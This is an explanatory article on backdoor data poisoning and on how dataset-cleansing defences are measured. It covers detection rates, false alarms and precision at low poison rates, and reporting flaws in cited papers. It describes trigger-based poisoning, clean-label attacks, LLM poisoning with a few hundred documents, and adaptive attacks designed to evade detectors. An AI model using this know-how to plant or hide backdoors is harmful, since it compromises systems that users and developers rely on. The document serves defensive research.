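# True and False Positives When Removing Backdoor-Poisoned Samples from Training Data

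## Backdoor poisoning and how a training set is cleansed

In a backdoor poisoning attack, an attacker adds a small number of altered examples to a machine-learning model's training set. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, although the US standards institute NIST (2025) also lists attacks on audio, text and malware detection.

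Some defences work on the dataset itself. The defender tries to find and remove the poisoned samples, then trains a new model on the rest. This can go wrong by leaving poisoned samples in or by removing clean ones, and a method that catches every poisoned sample can still remove many clean ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared nine detection methods in *SCR*. On a set of 50,000 photographs, one method caught every image poisoned by a simple patch attack but also flagged 11% of the clean images, roughly 5,600.

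### A patch in the corner

The best-known example is also one of the simplest. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the training images from a standard collection of handwritten digits, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and relabelled the copies as a digit of their choice. They then trained a network on the originals and copies together, and repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On test digits with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. On ordinary digits, its error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

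They then did the same to a detector of US street signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the patch and "speed limit" as the false label for stop signs. The resulting model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unaltered signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. The model also misclassified a real stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it.

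The yellow square is called the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class, and the relabelled stop signs in the training set are the poisoned samples. The poison rate is their share of the whole training set, which is easily confused with their share of the target class, a figure that is always larger. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes. They added 250 poisoned images to one class, which is about 0.5% of the whole set but 5% of the class's original size. In eight selected attacks of this kind, the trained models assigned between 74% and almost 100% of triggered test images to the target class. The two shares differ more when there are more classes. In one test on a hundred-class dataset, Yang and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the target class, and the poison rate was 0.1%.

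The poisoning rate can be far lower. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in a face-recognition system with around 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000, and it worked more than 90% of the time. For language models, the rate may matter less than the number of poisoned samples. In the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, though the larger models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

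### Dirty labels and clean labels

The attack on street signs is a dirty-label attack. The attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and gives them the target label. The attack's weakness is that any human can see these labels are wrong. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 images they knew to be clean. They then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each fitted its label. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images. Although this method is crude, a person looking through those 300 images would have uncovered the attack.

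In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that truly belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Just stamping the trigger on these images usually fails. When Tsipras and colleagues tried it on each class in turn, the attack exceeded a 50% success rate for only one, even with a quarter of the class's images patched. A network can already recognise a correctly labelled bird by its feathers and beak, so it can learn the class without relying much on the patch. The researchers therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger, either by blending each one slightly towards another class with a generative model or by adding a small perturbation computed to make a separate classifier misclassify it. The picture still looks like a bird to a person, but the trigger is now the easiest feature for the network to learn.

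Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples, as NIST notes, but they suit situations where the attacker cannot control the labels. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus software then labels it.

With either kind of attack, ordinary testing is nearly useless for detecting the backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested simple classifiers, such as logistic regression and random forests, on two small image datasets. The backdoor worked on at least 96.7% of triggered inputs in every condition. The largest loss of ordinary accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, at a poison rate of 20%. On the handwritten digits, accuracy never changed by more than 1.2 points.

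### What each side controls

The attacker in this setting contributes data and controls only some of the training samples. Studies differ in what else they assume the attacker knows. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) assumed one who may alter up to half of the dataset and who knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the likely defences. Such an attacker can design adaptive attacks to evade those defences. In both studies, someone else trains the model. Gu and colleagues had earlier assumed a more powerful attacker, who ran the training and could adjust its settings until the backdoor worked. Cleansing the dataset does not help against that attacker, because the victim receives a finished model.

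The defender holds the entire dataset and can inspect it, train any number of models on it and remove any samples. In the strictest setting, which Yang and colleagues adopt, the defender does not know the poison rate, the trigger, the target class, the type of attack, or even whether an attack has taken place. Many methods assume a clean reference set, a small collection of trusted samples. Yang and colleagues use 30 per class, and Qi and colleagues use 2,000 in total for CIFAR-10. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use no reference set, arguing that this setting is more practical, though much harder.

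### The cleansing pipeline

Most methods follow the same sequence, and the one that Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018 is a good early specimen.

To cleanse a training set, the defender usually starts by training a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way and letting the backdoor form, because the compromised model can then be used to detect the poisoned samples. Tran and colleagues found that poisoned images did not stand out in their raw pixels but did separate from clean ones in the network's internal representation (the list of numbers a late layer computes for each image). Training tends to amplify the trigger in this representation because the trigger predicts the label so well. Alternatively, the defender can use a model trained on other data, as Tsipras and colleagues did when they trained theirs on a small trusted set.

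Next the defender computes a suspicion score for every training sample. Tran and colleagues go class by class. Within a class they take each image's representation $R(x_i)$, subtract the class average $\bar{R}$, find the direction $v$ along which the images vary most, and score each image by how far it lies along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

If a class contains a cluster of poisoned images, the gap between that cluster and the rest of the class tends to be the largest source of variation, and the poisoned images get the high scores.

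Other methods score samples by their loss, a measure of how poorly the model's prediction fits the label. Whether high or low loss is suspicious depends on the model. Tsipras and colleagues looked for high loss because their classifier had never trained on the trigger, so its prediction for a mislabelled image would not fit the label. Zhao and Wressnegger looked for low loss because their model had trained on the poisoned data, and networks generally learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones.

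The defender then needs a cut-off to decide which samples to remove. Tran and colleagues assume an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples and remove one and a half times that many from each class, starting with the highest scores. Yang and colleagues instead derive a threshold from the scores of trusted images. Clean and poisoned samples usually overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. Zhao and Wressnegger observe that even after training, some clean samples have about the same loss as poisoned ones.

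Finally, the defender discards the samples above the cut-off and trains a new model from scratch. In one of the attacks by Tran and colleagues, with "bird" as the target class, the backdoor initially worked on 74.2% of triggered images. The removal step took out 193 of the 250 poisoned images, leaving 57. After retraining, the backdoor worked on 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without any poisoned images. Which samples are removed matters much more than the reduction in data. As a control on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues removed the same number of images from each class at random, and the backdoor still worked 93.6% of the time after retraining. When they removed the images their method had flagged, it worked 0.5% of the time.

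Other defences leave the poisoned samples in the training set and either change the training procedure so that the model does not learn the backdoor, or repair the model afterwards. Qi and colleagues argue that cleansing is attractive because it produces a dataset, which can be used to train any model. A defender could detect the poisoned samples with a small network, then train a much larger one with a different architecture on the cleansed data. Defences built into the training algorithm limit users to that algorithm, and often to particular architectures. A detector that finds only some of the poisoned samples is still useful, because some of the other defences need a few known poisoned samples.

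### Four outcomes and four measures

Every sample in the training set is either poisoned or clean, and the defence either flags it or keeps it. In an invented example, the training set contains 1,000 images of handwritten digits. An attacker has added a patch to 20 images of other digits and relabelled them as sevens, so the class of sevens now holds 120 images. Poisoned images make up 2% of the training set (the poison rate) and about 17% of the sevens (the target class). The defence scores all 1,000 images and flags the 67 that score above the cut-off.

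| | Flagged and discarded | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Clean | 49 (false positives) | 931 (true negatives) | 980 |

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of poisoned samples that the defence flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags.

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{poisoned samples flagged}}{\text{all poisoned samples}} = \frac{18}{20} = 90\%$$

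$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{clean samples flagged}}{\text{all clean samples}} = \frac{49}{980} = 5\%$$

The FPR is a fraction of all the clean images, so even when it is small, most of the images a defence removes can be clean, as 49 of the 67 were here. If all 300 inspected images count as flagged, the crude search by Tsipras and colleagues also had a low FPR, just under 0.6%, with a TPR of 20%, yet about 280 of the 300 were clean.

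TPR and FPR describe the sorting of the data. Two further measures describe the model that comes out at the end. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class. The usual definition leaves out test inputs that belong to the target class anyway, since putting those in the target class is no achievement of the attacker's:

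$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class}}{\text{all triggered inputs from other classes}}$$

Suppose the defender retrains on the 933 remaining digits and tests the new model on 200 fresh digits, 20 of each kind. The model classifies 184 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The defender then adds the patch to the 180 test digits that are not sevens, and the model classifies 9 of them as sevens, an ASR of 5%. A model trained on the uncleansed data might have had a clean accuracy of 93% and an ASR of 95%. In practice, only someone who knows the trigger can measure the ASR, which means the attacker or a researcher who planted the backdoor to study it.

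Even without a backdoor, a classifier can mistake some triggered images for the target class, so the ASR may stay above zero after successful cleansing. In one attack that Tran and colleagues aimed at the class "cat", a network trained on entirely clean data classified 8.0% of the triggered images as cats, so the 8.3% they measured after cleansing was about as low as they could have hoped for.

The four numbers for the toy dataset depend on where the defender sets the cut-off. A lower cut-off might flag all 20 poisoned digits and 147 clean ones, for a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 15%, while a higher one might flag 10 poisoned and 7 clean, for a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0.7%. Flagging more samples raises both rates. The defender cannot calculate either rate because he does not know which samples are poisoned.

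## How detection and false alarms are measured and reported

Researchers who plant the poison themselves can calculate both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, depends on these two rates and also on the poison rate.

### Rare poisons and precision

A detector with a high TPR and a low FPR can still have low precision when few of the samples are poisoned. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, 150 of them poisoned, and a detector flags every poisoned image (a TPR of 100%) and 5% of the clean ones (an FPR of 5%). The set contains 49,850 clean images, so the detector flags about 2,490 of them by mistake and about 2,640 images in total. Its precision is just under 6%, or about one poisoned image for every 18 flagged.

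Now suppose the attacker poisons 5,000 images and the detector works as well as before. It flags 2,250 of the 45,000 clean images, and its precision rises to 69% only because more of the images are poisoned.

In datasets collected from the web, the share of poisoned samples can be very low. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP, a method of training models to match images with captions. An attacker can achieve an almost perfect ASR by poisoning only 0.01% of the image-caption pairs, or 100 in a dataset of one million. With the same TPR and FPR as before, the detector would flag these 100 along with nearly 50,000 clean samples, so about one flagged sample in 500 would be poisoned.

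The general formula takes only a few steps. Let the dataset hold $N$ samples and let $p$ be the poison rate, so that $pN$ samples are poisoned and $(1-p)N$ are clean. The detector flags $\text{TPR} \cdot pN$ poisoned samples and $\text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)N$ clean ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p}{\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)}$$

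For the first example this gives $0.003 / (0.003 + 0.05 \times 0.997)$, or 5.7%. Written as a ratio, the formula separates what the detector contributes from what the attacker contributes:

$$\frac{\text{poisoned samples flagged}}{\text{clean samples flagged}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The detector in the example is 20 times as likely to flag a poisoned image as a clean one, but the dataset has 332 clean images for every poisoned one, so it raises about 17 false alarms for each poisoned image it finds. For half of the flagged samples to be poisoned, a detector that catches every poisoned sample needs an FPR of $p/(1-p)$, which is almost exactly the poison rate $p$.

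| Training set | Poisoned | Clean samples flagged at 5% FPR | Precision | FPR needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,250 | 69% | 11% |
| 50,000 | 150 | about 2,490 | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 50,000 | 0.2% | 0.01% |

If anything, this arithmetic overstates the detector's precision, because it holds the TPR and FPR constant as the poison rate falls. In practice the signal often weakens too. Qi and colleagues point out that poisoned and clean images separate less clearly in a network's internal representation when there are few poisons. An attacker who can succeed with fewer poisons may therefore lower precision both by making poisons rarer and by making them harder to detect.

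### Accuracy and F1

Some papers condense the result into a single number. Accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector sorts correctly, is the least useful of these. A detector that flags nothing in the 150-poison dataset is 99.7% accurate. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy beside recall and precision for several detectors. On traffic signs with 5% poison, HOLMES was 96.0% accurate although it found only 35.6% of the poisoned images. VisionGuard was 88.4% accurate, below the 95% it would have scored by flagging nothing, and only 23.2% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

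The F1 score is a better summary. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}}$$

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) uses F1 as its only measure of detection, on the grounds that a method should both catch poisons and avoid flagging clean images. But readers can't work out the numbers of true and false positives from F1 alone. In the dataset with 150 poisons, one detector might flag all 150 along with 150 clean images, while another flags 75 poisons and nothing else. Both have an F1 of 67%. The first removes 0.3% of the clean data, which hardly matters, while the second leaves 75 poisons in the training set, which may be enough for a working backdoor.

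F1 also depends on the poison rate, because precision does. Aseervatham and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in all their experiments. At that rate, a detector with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 1% has an F1 of 96%, but at a poison rate of 0.3% its F1 would be 38%. F1 scores measured at different poison rates are therefore not comparable, and a score measured at 10% is a poor guide to performance on a lightly poisoned dataset.

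### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector performs at every cut-off, whereas F1 describes only one. Researchers move the cut-off from the highest suspicion score to the lowest and plot the TPR against the FPR at each step. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A good detector's curve rises steeply at the start because the highest scores belong mostly to poisoned samples.

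In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) plot the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) for a detector based on scaled prediction consistency. The detector multiplies an image's pixel values by constants from 2 to 12 and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. The prediction tends to stay the same if the image contains a trigger and to change if the image is clean. They highlight a point where the TPR is 1.0 and the FPR is 0.2, which they describe as low. At that point, the detector finds every poisoned sample and flags a fifth of the clean data. Most of their tests used a poison rate of 10%, which on 50,000 images means removing 9,000 clean images along with 5,000 poisoned ones. With only 150 poisoned images, the same rates would remove 9,970 clean images, and precision would be 1.5%.

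Many papers report the area under the curve (AUC) because the whole curve is hard to fit in a table. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Its calculation does not use the poison rate, so it avoids the difficulty with F1, although the scores themselves may still change with the rate. One detector that Huang and colleagues tested looks for samples far from their neighbours. On a patch attack, its AUC was at least 99.8% for poison rates up to 5%, but fell to 63% at 10%, when many poisoned samples had other poisoned samples as neighbours. Comparing each sample with more neighbours restored the AUC to almost 100%.

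Huang and colleagues prefer the AUC to the FPR at 95% TPR, which they report in an appendix. They argue that nobody can set a cut-off that catches exactly 95% of the poisons in practice, so a measure of how well the scores rank the samples is more informative. They add that a somewhat higher FPR did not harm their models, partly because some of the clean pairs their detectors removed were of low quality.

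A defender has to choose one cut-off, but the AUC averages over all of them, including cut-offs that would discard half the dataset. When poisons are rare, only the part of the ROC curve with a very low FPR is useful, and that part contributes little to the AUC. Huang and colleagues trained on about 2.3 million image-caption pairs, and the same detector had an AUC of 99.86% against a patch attack and 99.88% against an attack that blends a faint picture into the image. At 95% TPR, its FPR was 0.25% for the patch and 0.03% for the blended picture. The poison rates were 0.01% and 0.1% respectively, so the detector would flag about 5,750 clean pairs to catch 218 patched ones, and about 690 clean pairs to catch 2,185 blended ones. Precision is roughly 4% for the patch attack and 76% for the blended one. Much of this gap comes from the difference in poison rate, and most of the rest from the difference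 in FPR, but a reader who saw only the two AUCs would expect similar precision.

On a clean-label attack with a poison rate of 0.07%, the detector had a high AUC of 97.1%, but its FPR at 95% TPR was 11.2%. At that threshold, removing about 1,530 of the 1,610 poisoned pairs would also remove about 258,000 clean ones.

### Measures at a fixed point

Some papers fix one of the two rates and report the other, which gives a more concrete number than the AUC. The FPR at 95% TPR is the share of clean data a defender would lose to catch 95% of the poisons. The other 5% would stay in the training data, which is about 8 samples in a set of 150 poisons but 250 in a set of 5,000. The FPR at 100% TPR is the share lost to catch every poison, but it depends entirely on the poisoned sample with the lowest score, so it can vary widely from run to run.

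The TPR at 5% FPR is the share of poisoned samples a detector finds when it wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. In the comparison of eight detectors by Qi and colleagues, SentiNet has an FPR of exactly 5.0% in every test, so its reported TPR is its TPR at 5% FPR. SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that most influenced the prediction and pastes it onto clean images to see whether their predicted class changes. On CIFAR-10, it found all the poisons from a patch attack but only 2.2% of those from an attack that blends a picture across the whole image, less than the 5% that random flagging would find.

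The 5% limit is a convention, and it is loose for rare poisons because it allows about 2,490 false alarms in the running example. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter 1% limit, which would still allow about 500.

Like the AUC, these fixed-point measures require the true labels, which the researcher uses to find the cut-off that gives a TPR of 95% or an FPR of 1%. They show what the scores could achieve with a well-placed cut-off, but a defender without the labels may place it badly. Pal and colleagues therefore also report results at the cut-off built into their method. Against a patch attack, the method detected every poisoned sample on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes. The FPR was 15.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

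### One name, two quantities

Papers don't all define the false positive rate (FPR) the same way, so readers need to check each paper's definition. The standard FPR is the number of clean samples flagged divided by the number of all clean samples. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method of Tran and colleagues to models that summarise computer code, instead divides by the number of all samples flagged. The result is one minus precision, which statisticians usually call the false discovery rate.

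The two can differ greatly. Suppose a set of 10,000 code samples contains 100 poisons, and the defender removes the 1,000 most suspicious samples. Le and colleagues used this poison rate and removal share. If the removed samples include every poison, the defender has also removed 900 clean samples.

$$\text{FPR as Le and colleagues define it} = \frac{900}{1{,}000} = 90\% \qquad \text{standard FPR} = \frac{900}{9{,}900} = 9.1\%$$

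Both numbers are correct, and the 90% is arguably more useful to anyone inspecting the flagged samples, but comparing it with a 9% from another paper would be misleading. In the example with 150 poisoned images, the standard FPR of 5% would become 94% if calculated the same way as the 90%.

The term "poison rate" is equally ambiguous. Riaño and colleagues attacked spiking neural networks, which process events as they arrive over time, by changing the timing of events in recordings of one class. In their test on handwritten digits, they altered 592 recordings and gave the poison rate as 10%, which is the share within the target class; the share of the whole training set is about 1%. They then tested two detectors on a pool that contained all 592 poisoned recordings but at most 3,000 clean ones from the same class, which raised the share to 16.5%. They disclose this and warn that both the detection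 results and the number of samples removed depend on the pool's rate.

Still, the pool affects how good the results look. On one network, the method of Tran and colleagues found every poison at an FPR of 1%. In the pool, that means about 30 false alarms and a precision of 95%. At the same FPR, all 60,000 recordings would produce about 594 false alarms, and precision would drop to 50%. The FPR might not stay the same, however, because a detector that estimates its statistics from the data may find poisons more easily when they make up a larger share of that data.

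When a paper reports several measures, readers can check them against each other. Stein and colleagues report that their detector, on traffic signs with 5% poison, had 98.36% accuracy, 98.49% recall and 98.83% precision. At that accuracy, 1.64% of the images were misclassified. Missed poisons make up less than 0.08% of the images, so nearly all of the errors should be false alarms, which would put precision at about 76% instead of 98.83%. The figures for VisionGuard in the same table are consistent. Perhaps Stein and colleagues counted a correctly flagged image as an error when their detector named the wrong type of trigger, but they define accuracy simply as the share of images classified correctly.

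The AUC and the FPR at 95% TPR also constrain each other. Huang and colleagues report an AUC of 99.95% and an FPR at 95% TPR of 9.46% for one detector on the same attack. If the TPR stays below 95% until the FPR reaches 9.46%, at least 0.47% of the total area lies above the curve, so the AUC cannot exceed 99.53%. Either one of the two numbers is wrong or they come from different runs.

### Choices that change the headline number

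Most papers test several attacks and report an average, which depends on the attacks the researchers chose. Aseervatham and colleagues ran 80 experiments, some with a single target class and some in which every class was a target. SCAn, an established detector, had an average F1 of 98.5% on patch attacks with one target and 0% on patch attacks with many. Its average over all 80 experiments was 55.4%, but their averages imply that it scored about 92% over the 48 single-target experiments and close to zero over the other 32. Their own method beat SCAn by 23 points overall but by only about 3 points on single-target attacks, so the two detectors would perform similarly for someone who expects only single-target attacks.

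Qi and colleagues' results for SCAn on CIFAR-10 show the same effect. SCAn's average TPR over eight attacks is 96%. Adding three attacks designed to evade this kind of detector lowers the average to 70%, because SCAn found none of their poisoned samples.

Averaging only over the favourable cases has a similar effect. Le and colleagues searched for better settings for their detector and report an average reduction in ASR of 41.67 percentage points. That average covers only the six of nine attack scenarios in which the usual settings were not the best. Over all nine, the average reduction is 27.8 points. They also picked the best setting for each scenario after measuring the ASR, which a defender cannot do without knowing the trigger.

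An average over repeated runs can hide a failed run, because detection often either works or fails completely. Qi and colleagues ran each test three times. For Activation Clustering, a method that splits the images of each class into two groups and suspects the smaller one, they report a mean TPR of 65.6% on the blending attack, with a standard deviation of 46.4. Two runs above 90% and one that found few or no poisons would produce such figures. Excluding the low run would raise the mean above 90%. Nothing suggests that Qi and colleagues excluded any runs, and readers can see the problem only because the paper reports the standard deviation.

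Riaño and colleagues were stricter with the same method. In two tests it had mean TPRs of 0.33 and 0.67, each with a standard error of 0.33, and they counted neither as a detection, saying that a single run produced the effect. That explanation suits the 0.33, which is consistent with one success in three runs. But the 0.67 is consistent with two successes in three, so dismissing it seems a little harsh. Three runs are too few to show how often a detector fails.

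A detector's results also depend on the information researchers give it. Le and colleagues note that studies of code models commonly apply the one-and-a-half-times rule of Tran and colleagues to the true number of poisons, which they consider unrealistic. Using the true number also limits the false alarms. With 150 poisons in 50,000 images, the method removes 225 images, so if it catches every poison it loses only 75 clean ones. Its precision is then two thirds, whatever the poison rate. A defender who knows only that the poison rate is at most 10%, and so removes 15% of the images, would discard 7,350 clean images to catch the same 150 poisons. A comparison can therefore mislead if it gives a baseline information no defender has, or if it gives that information to one method and not another.

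Finally, many evaluations include only poisoned datasets. On an unpoisoned dataset, the TPR is undefined because there are no poisons to find, and every removal is an error. This is probably the most common situation for a defender who screens all incoming data. Qi and colleagues also tested detectors on unpoisoned datasets, and some of the results differed considerably from those on poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, the method of Tran and colleagues flagged 4.2% of clean images under a simple patch attack but 15.0% when there was no attack. At the higher rate, a defender would wrongly remove 7,500 of 50,000 images. Another detector, which looks for unusual frequencies in images, flagged 0.8% of the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images but 34.4% of an unpoisoned set of traffic signs. The method that Qi and colleagues propose flagged 2.2% of the CIFAR-10 images and 3.3% of the traffic signs.

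### Figures that show the cost

Papers would settle most of these questions by reporting four counts: the poisoned samples flagged, the poisoned samples left in, the clean samples removed and the clean samples kept. The counts should come from the cut-off that the method itself sets. Readers can use them to calculate the TPR, the FPR under either definition, precision and F1. Recovering the counts from those metrics also requires the size of the dataset and the number of poisons. The approximate counts for the results above follow. Those for Huang and colleagues assume a cut-off at exactly 95% TPR.

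| Test | Training set | Poisoned | Poisons left | Clean samples lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, patch, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Pal and colleagues, patch, Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 540 |
| Huang and colleagues, patch | 2.3 million | 230 | 12 | 5,750 |
| Huang and colleagues, clean-label | 2.3 million | 1,610 | 80 | 258,000 |

Researchers should report the numbers of true and false positives for each attack and each run, and the number of samples removed from an unpoisoned copy of the dataset. They should also report how many clean samples were removed from each class, since a low overall FPR can hide the removal of a large share of one class. Finally, they should state what information the method was given about the poison rate or the target class.

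Results tables should give the number of poisoned samples left after cleansing in a separate column. Le and colleagues compared several measures with the ASR after retraining and found that recall was only weakly related to it, with a rank correlation of 0.31 between higher recall and a less successful attack. The share of the remaining data that is clean did better, at 0.76. Part of that advantage may come from pooling attacks of different sizes, because at a poison rate of 1% the two measures were almost equally good. This share is hard to interpret as a percentage, because a dataset with 1% poison is already 99% clean before any samples are removed. In one test on a code model, the share was 99.957% after cleansing, but the backdoor still worked every time with about 4 poisoned samples left in every 10,000.

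## Why clean samples are flagged along with the poisons

A defender who wants to catch more poisoned samples generally has to discard more clean ones. Qi and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem. The defender trains a model $\tilde{\theta}$ on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way and uses it to compute some characteristic $\phi$ of every sample, such as its internal representation or its loss. The defender then looks for the decision rule $\xi$ that solves

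$$\max_{\xi}\ \text{TPR}(\phi, \tilde{\theta}, \xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(\phi, \tilde{\theta}, \xi) \le \varepsilon$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of the clean data that the defender is willing to lose.

Defenders cannot calculate either rate, so existing detectors only approximate a solution, often by looking for clusters. But $\phi$ limits how well even a perfect decision rule could do. If $\phi$ is a single suspicion score, the rule is a cut-off, and changing the cut-off only moves the defender along the same ROC curve, so improving the curve requires a better score.

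A defender can get a better score by training the model differently. In a second version of the problem, Qi and colleagues let the defender choose both the training procedure and the decision rule. The best possible TPR can't go down, since ordinary training is still an option, and it goes up if another procedure separates the clean and poisoned samples further. Their proposed method, confusion training, is meant to increase this separation.

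### How overlap turns into false alarms

Suppose the scores of clean samples follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of poisoned samples follow another with the same spread and a mean $d$ higher. To catch 95% of the poisons, the defender has to put the cut-off 1.645 standard deviations below the poisoned mean. The FPR is then the part of the clean distribution that lies above the cut-off:

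$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi(d - 1.645)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

| Distance between the means | AUC | FPR at 95% TPR | FPR at 99% TPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 92% | 36% | 63% | 37% |
| 3 standard deviations | 98% | 9% | 25% | 75% |
| 4 standard deviations | 99.8% | 0.9% | 4.7% | 95% |

A score with a distance of 2 has a respectable AUC, but using it to remove 95% of the poisons also removes more than a third of the clean data. At a distance of 4, the same TPR can be reached while removing less than 1% of the clean data.

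Catching the last few poisons means discarding many more clean images. Even at a distance of 4, raising the TPR from 95% to 99% multiplies the FPR by five. In the running example of 150 poisons among 50,000 images, this catches about 6 more poisons and discards about 1,900 more clean images, or more than 300 for each extra poison. The poisons missed at 95% TPR are the lowest-scoring ones, so the defender has to lower the cut-off into the bulk of the clean distribution to catch them.

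Real scores may not be normally distributed. If the clean scores have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, a strict cut-off flags more clean samples than the table shows.

### Unusual but genuine samples

Some clean samples differ a lot from others in their class. The method of Tran and colleagues scores images along the direction in which their class varies most, whether or not poison causes the variation, so a high score means only that an image is unusual for its class. In an unpoisoned class of birds, for example, that direction might run from birds in the sky to birds on the ground, and the images at the far end would still get high scores.

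Some natural features work like triggers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of antlers in CIFAR-10. Earlier researchers had found that adding antlers to images of other classes makes models more likely to classify them as deer. A detector that looks for a small feature that strongly influences models towards one label could therefore flag genuine pictures of antlers. Khaddaj and colleagues also point out that many features that matter for accuracy on new data appear in only a few training examples. So the clean samples most at risk of removal may be among the hardest to replace.

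*SpecGuard* (2026), a run-time detector for language models, shows how much clean inputs can contribute to the overlap in scores. It uses a small model to predict a larger model's output and treats a low rate of accepted predictions as a sign of a trigger. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered queries had scores in the clean range. The false alarms came mainly from ordinary queries whose answers were short or hard to predict. Across 1,200 clean queries, the acceptance rate correlated with answer length at 0.53. SpecGuard screens queries rather than training data, but a score for training text could easily flag clean samples for being short in the same way.

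### Too few poisons to form a pattern

Detectors that search for clusters work best when the poisons make up a large share of the target class. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), the target class of a medical imaging dataset held 1,214 clean images and 471 poisoned ones (28%). Over five runs, clustering caught between 466 and 471 of the poisons and never flagged a clean image. In the running example, the 150 poisons would be about 3% of a class of 5,000, and a cluster that small is easier to confuse with ordinary variation.

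More poison does not always help detection, though. When half of the target class in CIFAR-10 was poisoned, the same tool flagged nothing. It has a safeguard that suppresses the alarm when the suspected cluster is too large. The paper suggests the tool may have split the class into two groups of similar size, but the researchers did not check whether those groups matched the clean and poisoned images.

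Scarcity alone also hides poisons less well than one might expect. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, blended a faint picture into a few CIFAR-10 images and tried to find them with SPECTRE, which applies robust statistics to the network's internal representation. SPECTRE caught 96.4% of the poisons when there were 150 and 97.0% when there were 100. With only 50, or 0.1% of the training set, it still caught 84.0%, and the backdoor worked just 8.7% of the time after retraining. Using fewer poisons also weakened the attack itself, since the ASR without any defence fell from 89.0% to 69.7%.

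### Poisons designed to blend in

An adaptive attack can do much more to close the gap between poisoned and clean samples. SPECTRE and several other detectors rely on latent separability, the assumption that a model trained on poisoned data represents poisoned and clean samples of the target class as two distinct groups. Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why the groups usually separate. The model may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it outweighs everything else in the image. Or it may learn a separate shortcut that predicts the target class whenever the trigger is present, without using the ordinary features.

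Their attack undermines both. The attacker adds the trigger to images from every class but gives only some of them the target label, leaving the rest correctly labelled. A model can't fit this training set by predicting the target label whenever the trigger is present, because some pictures of trucks with the trigger are labelled "truck". It has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, which brings its representations of poisoned images closer to those of clean ones.

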